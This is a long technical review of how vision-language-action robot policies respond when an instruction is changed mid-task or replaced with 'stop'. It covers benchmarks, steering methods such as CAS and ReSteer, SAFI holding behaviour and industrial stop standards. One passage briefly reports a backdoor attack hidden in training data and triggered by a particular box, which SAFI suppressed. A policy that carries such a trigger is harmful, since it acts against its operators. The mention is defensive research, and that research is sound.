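| Backbone, words that name the object | 0.782 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Backbone, last text token | 0.551 | 0.497 | 90% |
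| Action expert, first refinement step | 0.250 | 0.039 | 16% |
| Action expert, last refinement step | 0.737 | 0.141 | 19% |

The differences between instructions remain almost intact in the backbone, but more than 80% of the separation disappears in the action expert when the gripper is near the bottle. The first row is weak evidence on its own, because the vectors for "bowl" and "wine bottle" start out different and would probably stay different in any network. The second row is better evidence because the last text token is a line break that is identical in all four instructions, so any difference there must come from the backbone's processing of the words before it.

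This fits the data explanation. The action expert learns to reproduce recorded movements, and near the bottle, the recordings nearly always continue to the bottle. But the evidence is thin. The researchers traced only eight states, which they chose from 72 candidates before looking at any internal vectors. The table describes a single run, though they report the same general pattern in a second run.

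The instruction also rarely loses its effect completely. In one extreme state, π0.5 moved almost identically under four instructions, but in many other states its movements still pointed in distinguishable directions. A policy can therefore respond to a new instruction but move too little towards the new target, which would explain some of the failed switches in which the arm drifts between two objects.

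### Encoded but unused

Jiang and colleagues show that this can happen even when the arm isn't near the wrong object. They changed the instruction before the robot moved. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object contains six objects, and the benchmark's own instruction for each scene always names the same one. They named one of the other five instead, all visible and within reach, and recorded which object the robot went for. They did the same with two of the models in six physical scenes. The figures are percentages of trials.

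| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the scene's usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from NVIDIA. This count records where the arm headed as well as whether it finished, which the mid-task switching studies don't record. Clumsiness can't explain why the robots went to the usual object, because they then handled it competently. In simulation, they completed the old task in 70% to 95% of trials.

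LingBot-VA copes best with changed instructions in *DeRail*'s switching tests, but in LIBERO-Object it almost never goes for the requested object. The difference between the benchmarks probably explains this. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so the policy has to learn to use the instruction at least at the beginning. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has only ever had one target, so the policy can ignore the instruction. In both cases, the instruction stops mattering once the rest of the input identifies the task, which happens after the arm has moved in LIBERO-Goal and from the first step in LIBERO-Object.

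Jiang and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *When Vision Overrides Language* (Yu Fang and colleagues, 2026), with exposing the same kind of failure in VLAs. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, also asks for an alternative task that is feasible in an unchanged scene. Both tests concern which task the robot chooses in a familiar scene, whereas *DeRail* changes the instruction after the robot has started. Jiang and colleagues extend the finding to world-action models and then look for the missing instruction inside the network.

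Linear classifiers trained on the network's internal representation of the instruction identified the requested object almost perfectly for both π0.5 and GR00T, even though the robots rarely went for that object. This shows that the network doesn't lose the object's identity altogether, but it shows little more, because the instruction contains the object's name and a classifier needs only some trace of it.

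The words affect the movement to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues read out provisional actions from the layers of each network, changing the target in the instruction altered those actions, and substituting a random sentence altered them more. But in the trials, the altered movement usually wasn't towards the requested object.

They also used attention weights and the size of what each token passes on to estimate how much each type of input contributes to the movement. For π0.5, the instruction tokens' share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the physical robot and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark. For GR00T, it ranged from about 12% to 23%. A small share isn't necessarily a fault, because an instruction has far fewer tokens than an image, and a single word is enough to select a target if the network uses it properly.

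In the original π0.5, representations of the instruction clustered by requested object, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. To check this, Jiang and colleagues split the representations into 12 shared components and measured how much of each one's variation came from the scene and how much from the requested object. From the second layer onwards, the balance shifted towards the scene in every component. They found a similar shift in GR00T.

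This complicates *DeRail*'s conclusion that the loss occurs in the action expert. If fine-tuning has already reorganised the language backbone around scenes, the action expert may be receiving the object's name in a form that is harder to use. The two findings are compatible, because *DeRail* tests whether instructions remain distinguishable within one scene, while Jiang and colleagues measure whether scenes or objects account for more of the variation across many scenes. Neither paper establishes a cause, and Jiang and colleagues say so explicitly about theirs. One causal test would be to copy the internal vectors for "blue" into a run with the instruction "red" and check whether the arm changes direction.

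### Lock-in after fine-tuning on little data

Developers commonly fine-tune a large pretrained VLA on a small set of recordings of the target task. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) examine how the fine-tuned model handles instructions that were not in those recordings but involve objects and words the pretrained model had already learned. They distinguish two failures.

- Concept lock-in is a fixation on the objects or attributes in the fine-tuning data. After training on "put bread on plate", the robot puts the bread on the plate when the user asks for the apple.
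- Spatial lock-in is a fixation on a location. After training on "put right cup to box", the robot takes the right-hand cup when the user asks for the left.

The two kinds seem to arise in different parts of the network. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 recordings for each simulated task and 80 for each physical one. In a block-stacking task that swapped the roles of the blue and green blocks, ordinary fine-tuning left the network's attention on the blue block regardless of the instruction. They suspected that fine-tuning had damaged the visual encoder, the part of the network that processes images.

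When Huang and colleagues penalised changes to the visual encoder during fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with a new object or colour. It succeeded in none of 60 with a new location, and in none of 20 in a task that combined both kinds of change. Protecting the visual encoder therefore seems to prevent most concept lock-in, but not spatial lock-in. They attribute spatial lock-in to a bias in how the network generates movements. In the cup task, they removed their additional correction and gave the policy the images from a successful run towards the left-hand cup, and it still predicted movements to the right. This result comes from only one task, but it agrees with *DeRail*'s finding that the instruction has least effect in the action expert.

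A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on a much larger set of recordings did better, though unevenly. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in each of two tasks with a changed object or colour, 11 of 20 with a changed cup, and none of 20 when it had to open a door with a different label. More data seems to help most with the kinds of variation included in that data.

Lock-in differs somewhat from a failed mid-task switch. Huang and colleagues give the robot, from the start, an instruction that was absent from the fine-tuning data. In *DeRail*, the policy has learned both tasks and can do either from the beginning. Both problems involve a gap in the recordings, which lack the instruction in the first case and the combination of instruction and position in the second. The policies in the switching studies had also been fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks, so lock-in may have made their results worse.

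### Why Hi Robot's motion policy seemed almost flawless

These findings seem to conflict with Shi and colleagues' report that π0, the low-level policy in Hi Robot, executed an expert's typed commands almost flawlessly. In *DeRail*, the same type of model completed only 13.3% of switches made at step 25. Differences in training data and command timing can account for much of the gap.

In Hi Robot's training data, the label usually changes every one to three seconds. When the robot has just dropped a cup into a bin, there may be five other items left on the table, and only the label, not the image, identifies the one the operator picked up next. The network therefore has to use the words in the label to predict the next movement whenever one skill ends and another begins. A LIBERO-Goal recording has only one point where the network needs the words, at the beginning.

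Labels for small movements probably help too. An operator may make such a movement from many positions and for many reasons, so it is hard to predict from the scene when it will happen.

The timing of the commands probably helped too. The expert chose commands that seemed likely to succeed, so most of them presumably came near the end of a skill, where the training data makes the words most useful. Halfway through a grasp, the recordings have the same gap as LIBERO's.

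The same explanation applies to the version of Hi Robot without a high-level policy, in which π0 received the user's remarks directly and didn't react to them. If π0 responds to unfamiliar sentences as the LIBERO policies respond to random ones, it would act based on the scene, so it would probably keep clearing a half-cleared table.

If this account is right, the motion policy is least likely to respond to a new command in the middle of a skill. But if a system like Hi Robot waits up to three seconds for the skill to end before sending the user's correction, the robot may already have done what the user objected to.

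## Commands to stop or hold still

A user who sees the arm heading for the wrong object may not have time to explain what it should do instead, and will probably just say "stop". That command is harder for a policy trained by imitation to follow than a change of task.

A robot told to switch from the red block to the blue one has at least been trained on recordings of someone picking up the blue block, but its training data usually has no recording of someone stopping. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still.

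A stop command also leaves less room for error than the switching tests, where a policy could wander for several seconds and still pass. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions per prediction, so keeping the arm still for 100 actions takes 13 predictions in a row with almost no movement. If each prediction had a 95% chance of keeping the arm still, independently of the others, the arm would stay in place for all 100 actions about half the time.

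It isn't always clear what "stop" should mean. An arm about to knock over a glass should freeze. A robot pouring coffee should first turn the pot upright, one holding a hot pan should perhaps put it down, and one that has caught somebody's sleeve should let go and withdraw. Even freezing involves a choice about the gripper, because opening it drops whatever the arm is carrying.

### Moving without a valid instruction

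Jang and colleagues tested whether policies hold still when nobody has given them a task. They ran six trained models in LIBERO-Goal, each from 200 starting arrangements. The instruction was either blank, "do something" or "xxx". The robot counted as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved less than 5 centimetres in 300 steps.

The robot moved in all 3,600 of these episodes. With an empty instruction, five of the models completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. Each model also tended towards one task, which was the same for all three inputs. For π0.5, it was putting the bowl on the plate.

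Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. When the instruction instead named a different task that was possible in the scene, they did that task 92% and 96% of the time. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction determines which task these models carry out, but not whether they start one. If so, "stop" may have little effect on a policy that has no recorded response to it, just as "remain still" had about the same effect as a random sentence in the experiments described earlier.

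They also examined four safeguards, each of which failed in a different way.

- A written rule. They put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. None of the six models held still. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- A gate. Before the robot moves, software compares the action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty one. It lets the robot start only if they differ by more than the policy's usual random variation. For five models, this kept the robot still in at least 96% of episodes without a task. For π0.5, it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of the real instructions.
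- Training to hold still. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 three times with different random seeds, replacing about 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and the matching actions with zero motion. The robot then completed no task in 1,800 episodes without a valid instruction, but it often drifted. Depending on the input, it held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes with one seed and in 1% to 57% with another. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three versions always moved, and they completed an unrequested task in 66% to 70% of episodes.
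- An interlock that blocks movement when there is no instruction. Jang and colleagues worked out its effect from the episodes they already had. It would prevent the unrequested tasks that follow an empty instruction, but it would let "do something" and "xxx" through. With those inputs, π0.5 completed a task in 180 and 173 of 200 episodes.

The arm drifts because each action these policies output is a change in the gripper's position, and small errors add up. An error of a sixth of a millimetre per action, always in the same direction, moves the arm 5 centimetres over 300 actions.

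The gate and the interlock each run only once, before the robot moves, so neither would help a user who objects partway through. Running the gate continuously might not work either. Jang and colleagues used only the first prediction because the chunks for different instructions differ most there. Later in a task, the chunks for a valid instruction and an empty one may be so similar that the gate would halt the robot during ordinary work. The gate's holding command also opens the gripper, which is harmless at the start but not when the robot is carrying something.

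### Training a policy to "remain still"

*DeRail* trains a policy on a stop instruction, then tests that instruction in the middle of a task. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 additional trajectories labelled "remain still". Each lasted 20 steps and began with the arm somewhere in the area covered by the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. The recorded action was zero motion with the gripper open. To preserve the policy's other skills, they mixed in 50 ordinary demonstrations, five for each of the ten tasks.

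They then let the policy begin each task normally and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, for a total of 50 runs. The software discarded the rest of the old action chunk, so leftover actions don't explain the movement that followed. The table shows how far the gripper travelled after the change and how far it ended up from its position at that moment.

| Steps after the change | Mean path | Mean distance from the starting point |
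|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.85 cm | 7.07 cm |
| 50 | 20.44 cm | 12.68 cm |
| 100 | 41.29 cm | 23.20 cm |

At 20 steps a second, the arm's mean speed was about 8 centimetres a second in all three parts of the test, so it did not slow down over time. It moved almost in a straight line for the first second, when its path was only slightly longer than the straight-line distance between its start and end points. After 100 steps, the gripper was more than 10 centimetres from its starting point in all 50 runs, which small tremors around a fixed position could not produce.

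However, this result comes from one model with very little training in stopping. The 100 trajectories add up to 100 seconds of standing still, and a larger set might have worked better. *DeRail* doesn't report the same distances for the policy before this training, so the experiment shows that the training was insufficient but not whether it helped. It also doesn't report whether the trained policy stays still when "remain still" is its instruction from the start.

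Another limitation is that the gripper is open and empty in every stop trajectory. If the policy had learned this response perfectly and used it while carrying a bottle, it would have dropped the bottle.

### Learning to hold instead of finishing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, deal directly with the closed gripper. They aim to remove one designated task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, from a policy's repertoire while keeping the others. They then test whether the edited policy also abandons that task when it is already under way.

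In this test, the original policy starts the task and the edited policy takes over. The early takeover comes ten steps after the gripper first closes, and the later one comes halfway between that point and completion. The researchers record whether the robot finishes the prohibited task and whether there is a physical incident, such as a dropped object.

Some policies that don't do a prohibited task when run from the start will finish it after a takeover. As a comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one policy to return the arm to its home position when given the prohibited instruction. When run from the start, this policy never turned on the stove, but it did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. When the prohibited task was placing the bottle, the policy never finished it after a takeover, but 65% of the later takeovers involved an incident. A test that only checked whether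 the bottle reached the rack would count those takeovers as successes.

Their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), reuses the recordings of the prohibited task. It keeps the images and the instruction but replaces the actions in every chunk:

- The six numbers that move the arm become a command for zero motion.
- The gripper number repeats the gripper command from the first action of the recorded chunk, so a gripper that is closed around a bottle should stay closed.

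Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

L = E_p[ℓ(Â, Ā)] + E_r[ℓ(Â, A)]

Here Â is the chunk the network predicts, Ā is the holding chunk, A is the chunk the human recorded, and ℓ is the mean absolute difference between two chunks. E_p averages over recordings of the prohibited task, and E_r averages over recordings of the tasks the robot should keep. Without the first term, the policy still finished the prohibited task in at least 99.7% of takeovers in the two suites used for this test. Without the second, it could no longer do any of the other tasks.

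The table shows results for 11 prohibited tasks, as percentages averaged over three LIBERO suites. NPO-RT, a method adapted from research on unlearning in language models, trains the policy away from the recorded actions of the prohibited task.

| Policy | Finishes prohibited task from the start | Finishes it after takeover | Incidents after takeover | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
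| Original | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
| Return to home position | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

SAFI reduces completion after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded incidents. The original policy had a recorded incident rate of 12.1%, but this comparison overstates the improvement because most of those incidents were objects successfully put in a basket that the measure counted as drops.

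The timing of the training examples matters. When Liu and colleagues used holding targets only from before the gripper first closed, the policy still didn't do the prohibited task when it started from the beginning, but after a takeover it finished the task in 98.7% to 100% of trials. With the same number of examples spread over the whole task, it did so in only 0.6%. Timing may also help explain *DeRail*'s result, since its stop trajectories all had an open gripper. It can't be the full explanation, because *DeRail* changed the instruction within the first 25 steps, when the gripper was probably still empty in most runs.

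SAFI's holds are also imperfect. Nearly all its remaining failures came from one task, moving a bowl from between a plate and a small dish. When the researchers doubled the test length for that task's suite to 440 steps, the share of the task's trials that ended with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The tests used one model and one training seed, all in simulation, and excluded any task in which holding still would have been unsafe.

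These experiments don't test whether the policy obeys a user who says "stop". After the takeover, the policy still receives the prohibited instruction, which the developer has already trained it to respond to by holding. It could also learn to hold from the camera images alone, whenever they show a bottle in the gripper near the rack. In a further experiment, the prohibited behaviour was an attack hidden in the training data and triggered by a particular box. Recordings with and without the attack could have the same instruction, so only the box distinguished them. SAFI still reduced the attack's success rate from 87.5% to zero.

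To obey a spoken stop, the policy would need to respond to the same image differently depending on the instruction. With a bottle in the gripper, it should carry on if the instruction is "put the bottle on the rack" and hold still if the instruction is "stop".

A user's stop command may also not need a trained response. To check which tasks were suitable, Liu and colleagues used a simple script that commanded the arm to hold. In the two suites where they measured displacement, the script kept the object closer to its position at takeover than SAFI did, with means of 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres for the script and 1.5 to 4.8 for SAFI. SAFI is useful when nobody is there to say "stop", but if someone does say it, software can run the script, provided it recognises the command.

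### Sending the halt around the policy

VITA-E runs two copies of a VLA, one that acts and one that listens. When the listening copy outputs a halt marker, the software stops the robot, so the acting copy never has to produce a stationary action.

To teach the model when to produce the halt marker, Xiaoyu Liu and colleagues inserted "Stop!" at random points in recordings of ordinary tasks. The correct output at those points is the marker and a short spoken confirmation. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, the training data therefore contains similar images with and without a request to stop. Producing a marker is also easier than holding an arm still, because the model has to get it right only once.

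They report a very high success rate for emergency stops on a physical humanoid and say that all motion ceases "instantly", which can't be literally true because processing speech and braking both take time. If the marker appears and the software works, the arm stops regardless of what the acting copy would have done next. But the design guarantees less than a safety mechanism should, because a neural network has to recognise the request and could miss one in a noisy room or in unfamiliar words.

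A keyword detector, like the one in *Mirror Eyes*, removes the VLA from this process. It can still misrecognize speech, and its list of keywords may not include "wait, wait, wait". Both designs also depend on a microphone, a computer and ordinary robot software, any of which can fail without warning.

### Emergency stops and cutting the power

Industrial robots have stop functions that don't require the robot to understand language. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for these machines, is ISO's *Robotics* (2025). iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a catalogue summary, lists requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger a protective stop.

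The standard also sets requirements for how well safety functions perform and how they detect failures. These requirements are the main difference between a safety-rated stop and a spoken command. If a microphone fails, the user may find out only when the robot doesn't respond. Engineers design a safety-rated stop circuit so that likely faults either trigger a stop or show up before anyone needs the button. The button has the same effect whatever the policy predicts or its cameras show.

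Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 gives the strongest guarantee that the motors won't drive the arm any further, because it works even if the control software has crashed. However, things can still move once the power is off. Industrial arms usually have brakes that lock the joints, but a gripper that relies on suction or an electromagnet may drop its load. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so if it loses power while standing, it can fall on the person who pressed the button.

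A category 1 stop leaves the power on long enough for an arm to slow down smoothly, and a humanoid could in principle use that time to crouch or put down what it is carrying. A category 2 stop lets the robot keep its balance or grip for as long as necessary. But both need working motors and control software, and someone may have pressed the button because one of these failed. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting the load and relying on as few working systems as possible.

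The normal stop in ISO 10218 is closer to what most users mean by "stop". According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, it should stop the robot safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load, and should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A developer could connect a halt marker or a keyword detector to the normal stop and keep the emergency stop button as a less convenient but more dependable backup for when speech fails. The button helps only a user who can reach it.

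ISO 10218 doesn't require manufacturers to provide any of these stops on a robot that clears tables at home. The standard covers only industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots in places the public can access. Manufacturers of household robots may still have to meet other safety rules.

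## Training and inference methods that restore responsiveness

Stopping the arm can prevent a mistake, but it doesn't carry out the user's correction. To make policies easier to redirect, researchers have changed the training data, the range of commands a policy accepts, and the movements it outputs while it runs. Some methods need new recordings, others need a list of the tasks that might interfere, and all of them leave some kinds of correction unreliable.

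### Recordings in which the task changes

Ordinary recordings never show one arm position followed by two different movements under two instructions. ReSteer, the method that Chen and colleagues propose alongside their switching test, manufactures such examples from existing demonstrations:

1. Software labels every recorded state as pre-grasp, transport or place, based on the distance to the object, the gripper opening and the object's height.
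2. It picks a starting state from one task, favouring states with a low CMI, where the instruction has little effect on the movement.
3. It searches the demonstrations of another task for the state with the same label that the arm can reach by the shortest path.
4. It joins the two states with a straight-line movement. The rest of the other task follows, under the new instruction.

For instance, if the arm is moving towards the oven, the new data can include a movement from that point on its path towards the bowl, labelled "put the bowl in the sink".

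Training on these joined examples doesn't make switching reliable. In a second stage, the policy attempts switches itself, and the researchers add its successful runs to the training data and train it again. If the policy always fails at a particular switch, this stage adds no examples of it.

In simulation, the joined examples raised π0.5's average switching success on LIBERO-Goal by 8.8 percentage points, and the two stages together raised it by about 11, from 40% to roughly 51%. The gain varied with the task the robot was leaving, from 5 points for putting the bowl on the cabinet to 14 for turning on the stove. It was generally larger for later switches.

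Ten tasks allow 90 switches between them, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. A developer could hardly record every switch, but may not need to. When Chen and colleagues generated data for only 20 of the 90 switches, success rose by 3.9% on those and by 3.7% on the other 70. These gains are small but nearly equal, which suggests that the policy became more responsive to instructions in general rather than just memorising particular transitions.

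Choosing the starting states by CMI seems to matter less. On a physical robot, a policy trained on 50 low-CMI examples switched from the oven to the sink in 80% of trials, compared with 75% for one trained on 50 randomly chosen examples.

Two methods from 2025 also try to fill the gap in the data. CAST, used mainly for robot navigation, generates alternative instructions for similar observations. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to manipulation, giving the policy only the first few actions of each joined movement. This helped less than ReSteer did, which they attribute to the missing remainder of the movement. SwitchVLA gives the policy information about how far the current task has progressed. According to Chen and colleagues, it relies on hand-designed phases and labels, and it interrupts the motion by returning the arm to a stage before contact.

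Other kinds of additional training don't necessarily help. *DeRail* tested OpenVLA-OFT+, a version of OpenVLA-OFT released with LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes. OpenVLA-OFT+ averaged 20.6% over the four LIBERO-Goal switching times, compared with 21.9% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### The kitchen trials

Chen and colleagues also tried ReSteer on a real robot arm in a mock kitchen with an oven, a shelf, a sink, a bowl and a tea bag. They report switching success of 7% for π0.5 as released, 33% after ordinary fine-tuning on kitchen demonstrations and 73% with ReSteer. These averages cover three switching scenarios. Their detailed results cover five switches, and they changed between the March 2026 version of the paper and the conference version in July:

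| Switch | π0.5 as released | Fine-tuned | ReSteer, March | ReSteer, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven to shelving the bowl, before the grasp | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Shelving the bowl to oven, before the grasp | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Tea bag to shelving the bowl, before the grasp | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Shelf to sink, bowl in the gripper | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Oven to tea bag, at the end of the first task | 0 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
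| Mean (calculated) | 24 | 40 | 84 | 93 |

No single selection of rows in either version produces all three averages (7%, 33% and 73%), and the averages stayed the same in July although two rows had improved. Individual rows are therefore safer to quote. The overall conclusion doesn't depend much on this choice, because ReSteer succeeds a little more than twice as often as ordinary fine-tuning in either set of figures.

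In the March version, the researchers had not run the second stage on the physical robot. The July version reports results from that stage for the last two switches in the table. Before it, ReSteer scored the same as ordinary fine-tuning on both switches, so the whole gain there appears to have come from the policy's practice on its own successes, not from the joined examples.

The first row is odd because the released policy shelved the bowl in only 20% of ordinary trials, but in 100% of trials in which it had first been told to close the oven. The number of trials was presumably small. ReSteer modestly lowered success at closing the oven with no switch, from 100% to 80%, though success with the tea bag rose from 60% to 70%.

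### Commands smaller than a task

A user who sees the gripper going for the wrong banana might say "further right", but a policy trained on commands like "put the banana on the plate" has little use for that. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, train a VLA to accept six styles of command:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
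- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- small motions, such as "move left"
- gripper traces, a list of image positions for the gripper to pass through
- points, such as "grasp the object at" a given image position
- combinations of these.

The commands were generated automatically from Bridge, a public set of robot recordings. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in each recording, and Google's Gemini then split the recording into subtasks and described each subtask in every command style. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaces the usual label at each frame.

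To test what the policy could do with good guidance, the researchers had a person watch the robot and change the command as needed, at least two seconds apart. With all six command styles available, the person got the robot to complete nearly every task. Each finer style also worked better on its own than whole-task commands, but no style was best in every case. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the person could indicate an object whose name the policy hadn't learned. Small motions worked best for tasks involving spatial relations. Given the command "move left", the policy tended to head for an object on the left instead of moving left regardless of what was there.

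A vision-language model can replace the person giving commands. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 choose a new command every 20 steps, using a record of its earlier commands and the images that followed. In one run, the robot reached for a mushroom when the task required a hammer, and Gemini issued the command "move right and up to the hammer handle". A version limited to subtask commands sometimes detected the same kind of error but could do little except repeat "reach for the hammer". The version with all the command styles made more progress on every multi-step task.

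These trials include mid-movement corrections, but the user's goal stays the same, so they don't measure how often a change of task succeeds. The training data also shares a limitation with Hi Robot's invented remarks, since every command describes what the human operator did next. Small motions probably reduce the problem, as in Hi Robot, so a user could tell the arm to move up, away from the old object, and then name the new one.

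### Subtracting the pull of the old task

*DeRail* proposes Counterfactual Action Steering (CAS), which doesn't change the policy's weights and so can be used when retraining isn't possible. CAS runs the policy on the same images, once with the new instruction and again with the instructions of other tasks that might be pulling the arm off course. It then steers the movement away from what the policy would do for those other tasks.

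To find the interfering tasks, CAS compares the gripper's position p with the positions in each task's demonstrations:

d_i(p) = average distance from p to the K nearest recorded positions of task i

A small d_i means that many demonstrations of task i pass close by. CAS keeps the tasks, other than the target, whose distance is below a threshold, and corrects every action in the chunk:

a_final = a_target + Σ w_h · (a_target − a_h), with w_h = λ / d_h

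Here a_target is the action the policy predicts for the new instruction, a_h is the action it predicts for interfering task h, and λ sets the overall strength. Closer tasks get a larger weight. The simulation experiments cap each weight at 0.6 so that a very small distance can't cause a huge correction.

Take one coordinate of the movement, in which positive numbers move the gripper towards the red block. The user has just asked for the blue one. With the instruction "blue", the policy outputs 0.2, so the arm would continue slowly towards the red block. With the instruction "red", it outputs 0.8. If the weight is 0.6, the corrected action is

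0.2 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.16

and the arm reverses direction. If both instructions had produced 0.2, the correction would have been zero. CAS can therefore only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. It also moves the arm away from the old task, which isn't always the same as moving it towards the new one.

Corrections probably rarely reverse the commanded movement completely. In the successful LIBERO runs that *DeRail* analysed, with π0.5 as the policy, the correction turned the movement by about 10 degrees on average.

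The table shows the percentage of successful switches without and with CAS, for the latest LIBERO switch in the main test and the two later CALVIN ranges.

| Policy | LIBERO, step 25 | CALVIN, 15 to 21 | CALVIN, 21 to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.2 / 15.6 | 5.4 / 13.8 | 0.0 / 4.6 |
| π0 | 13.3 / 23.3 | 6.7 / 45.4 | 0.0 / 20.4 |
| π0.5 | 34.4 / 44.4 | 5.8 / 54.6 | 0.8 / 14.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 20.0 / 34.4 | 0.4 / 19.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
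| LingBot-VA | 58.9 / 65.6 | 9.6 / 25.0 | 0.0 / 17.1 |

CAS improved every policy in every setting of the main test, but by widely varying amounts. For π0.5, it raised success in the middle CALVIN range from 5.8% to 54.6%, but added only 10 percentage points at step 25 in LIBERO.

Several comparisons suggest that the direction of the correction matters. Enlarging the predicted movement worsened performance, as did reversing the correction. A related method, CAG-TF, contrasts the prediction for the new instruction with one made without any instruction. It helped π0.5 on LIBERO, though less than CAS did, and had mixed effects on π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. Identifying the interfering task therefore seems more effective than strengthening the influence of language in general.

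### The same correction on a physical arm

*DeRail* tested CAS on an AIRBOT Play arm with π0 as the policy, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of lifting a red block and 50 of lifting a blue one. The instruction changed from one block to the other at step 20 or 30, and each setting had 20 trials.

| Switch | Step | π0 alone | With CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue to red | 20 | 7/20 | 13/20 |
| Red to blue | 20 | 7/20 | 15/20 |
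| Blue to red | 30 | 2/20 | 10/20 |
| Red to blue | 30 | 6/20 | 14/20 |

Overall, the arm lifted the right block in 22 of 80 trials without CAS and in 52 of 80 with it. The researchers matched block positions between the two conditions, so easier layouts can't explain the gap. This policy outputs changes in joint angles instead of gripper movements, which shows that the subtraction can work with more than one action representation. The test is about as simple as possible, with two identically shaped blocks and a list of two tasks.

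### What CAS needs to know

Because CAS can run the policy several times per prediction, it raised π0's average prediction time from 102 to 157 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor. At the speed assumed in the earlier delay example, the arm would move about 1.4 centimetres in that extra time. The increase stays small because CAS queries only nearby tasks, on average 0.6 additional ones per prediction. The software could also run all the instructions through the network as one batch.

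A bigger restriction is that CAS needs an instruction and a set of recorded positions for every task that might interfere. This is easy with four tasks in a simulator, but in a home the policy might be drawn towards a task that no developer had listed.

A simpler version of CAS avoids most of this by subtracting only the robot's previous task, with a fixed weight. The robot's software already has that instruction, so this version needs no list or recorded positions. With π0 in the middle CALVIN range, it succeeded in 35.4% of switches, compared with 6.7% for the policy alone and 45.4% for full CAS. Subtracting every other task with a fixed weight succeeded in 23.3%, presumably because some of those tasks were not affecting the arm. The researchers chose the best of five weights for each fixed-weight version using the test itself, so the 35.4% and 23.3% figures may be slightly too high.

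CAS isn't a way to stop the robot. Its formula amplifies the difference between two predicted movements and has no preference for zero motion.

### Training on the corrected runs

CAS can also produce training data. *DeRail* collected successful switches made with CAS, kept only the part after the instruction changed, and fine-tuned the policy on them. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the same number of successful switches that the policy had made by itself. They then tested both copies without CAS. The figures are success rates for π0.5:

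| Test | Original | Trained on its own successes | Trained on CAS successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, step 25 | 34.4 | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| LIBERO, step 30 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| CALVIN, 9 to 15 | 23.3 | 32.5 | 57.1 |
| CALVIN, 15 to 21 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 23.8 |

The switches in the new training data occur at step 25 in LIBERO and between steps 9 and 15 in CALVIN, so the second and fourth rows test later switches than any in that data. At step 25 in LIBERO, results for the two kinds of training data differ by only three runs out of 90, and most of the gain comes from training on switches of either kind. In CALVIN, the source of the training runs clearly matters.

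One reason may be that the corrected runs are better examples. Among successful LIBERO runs that began from the same switching states, the CAS runs were 13% shorter, and some had fewer missed grasps. A policy trained on its own successful runs also learns any clumsy movements in them.

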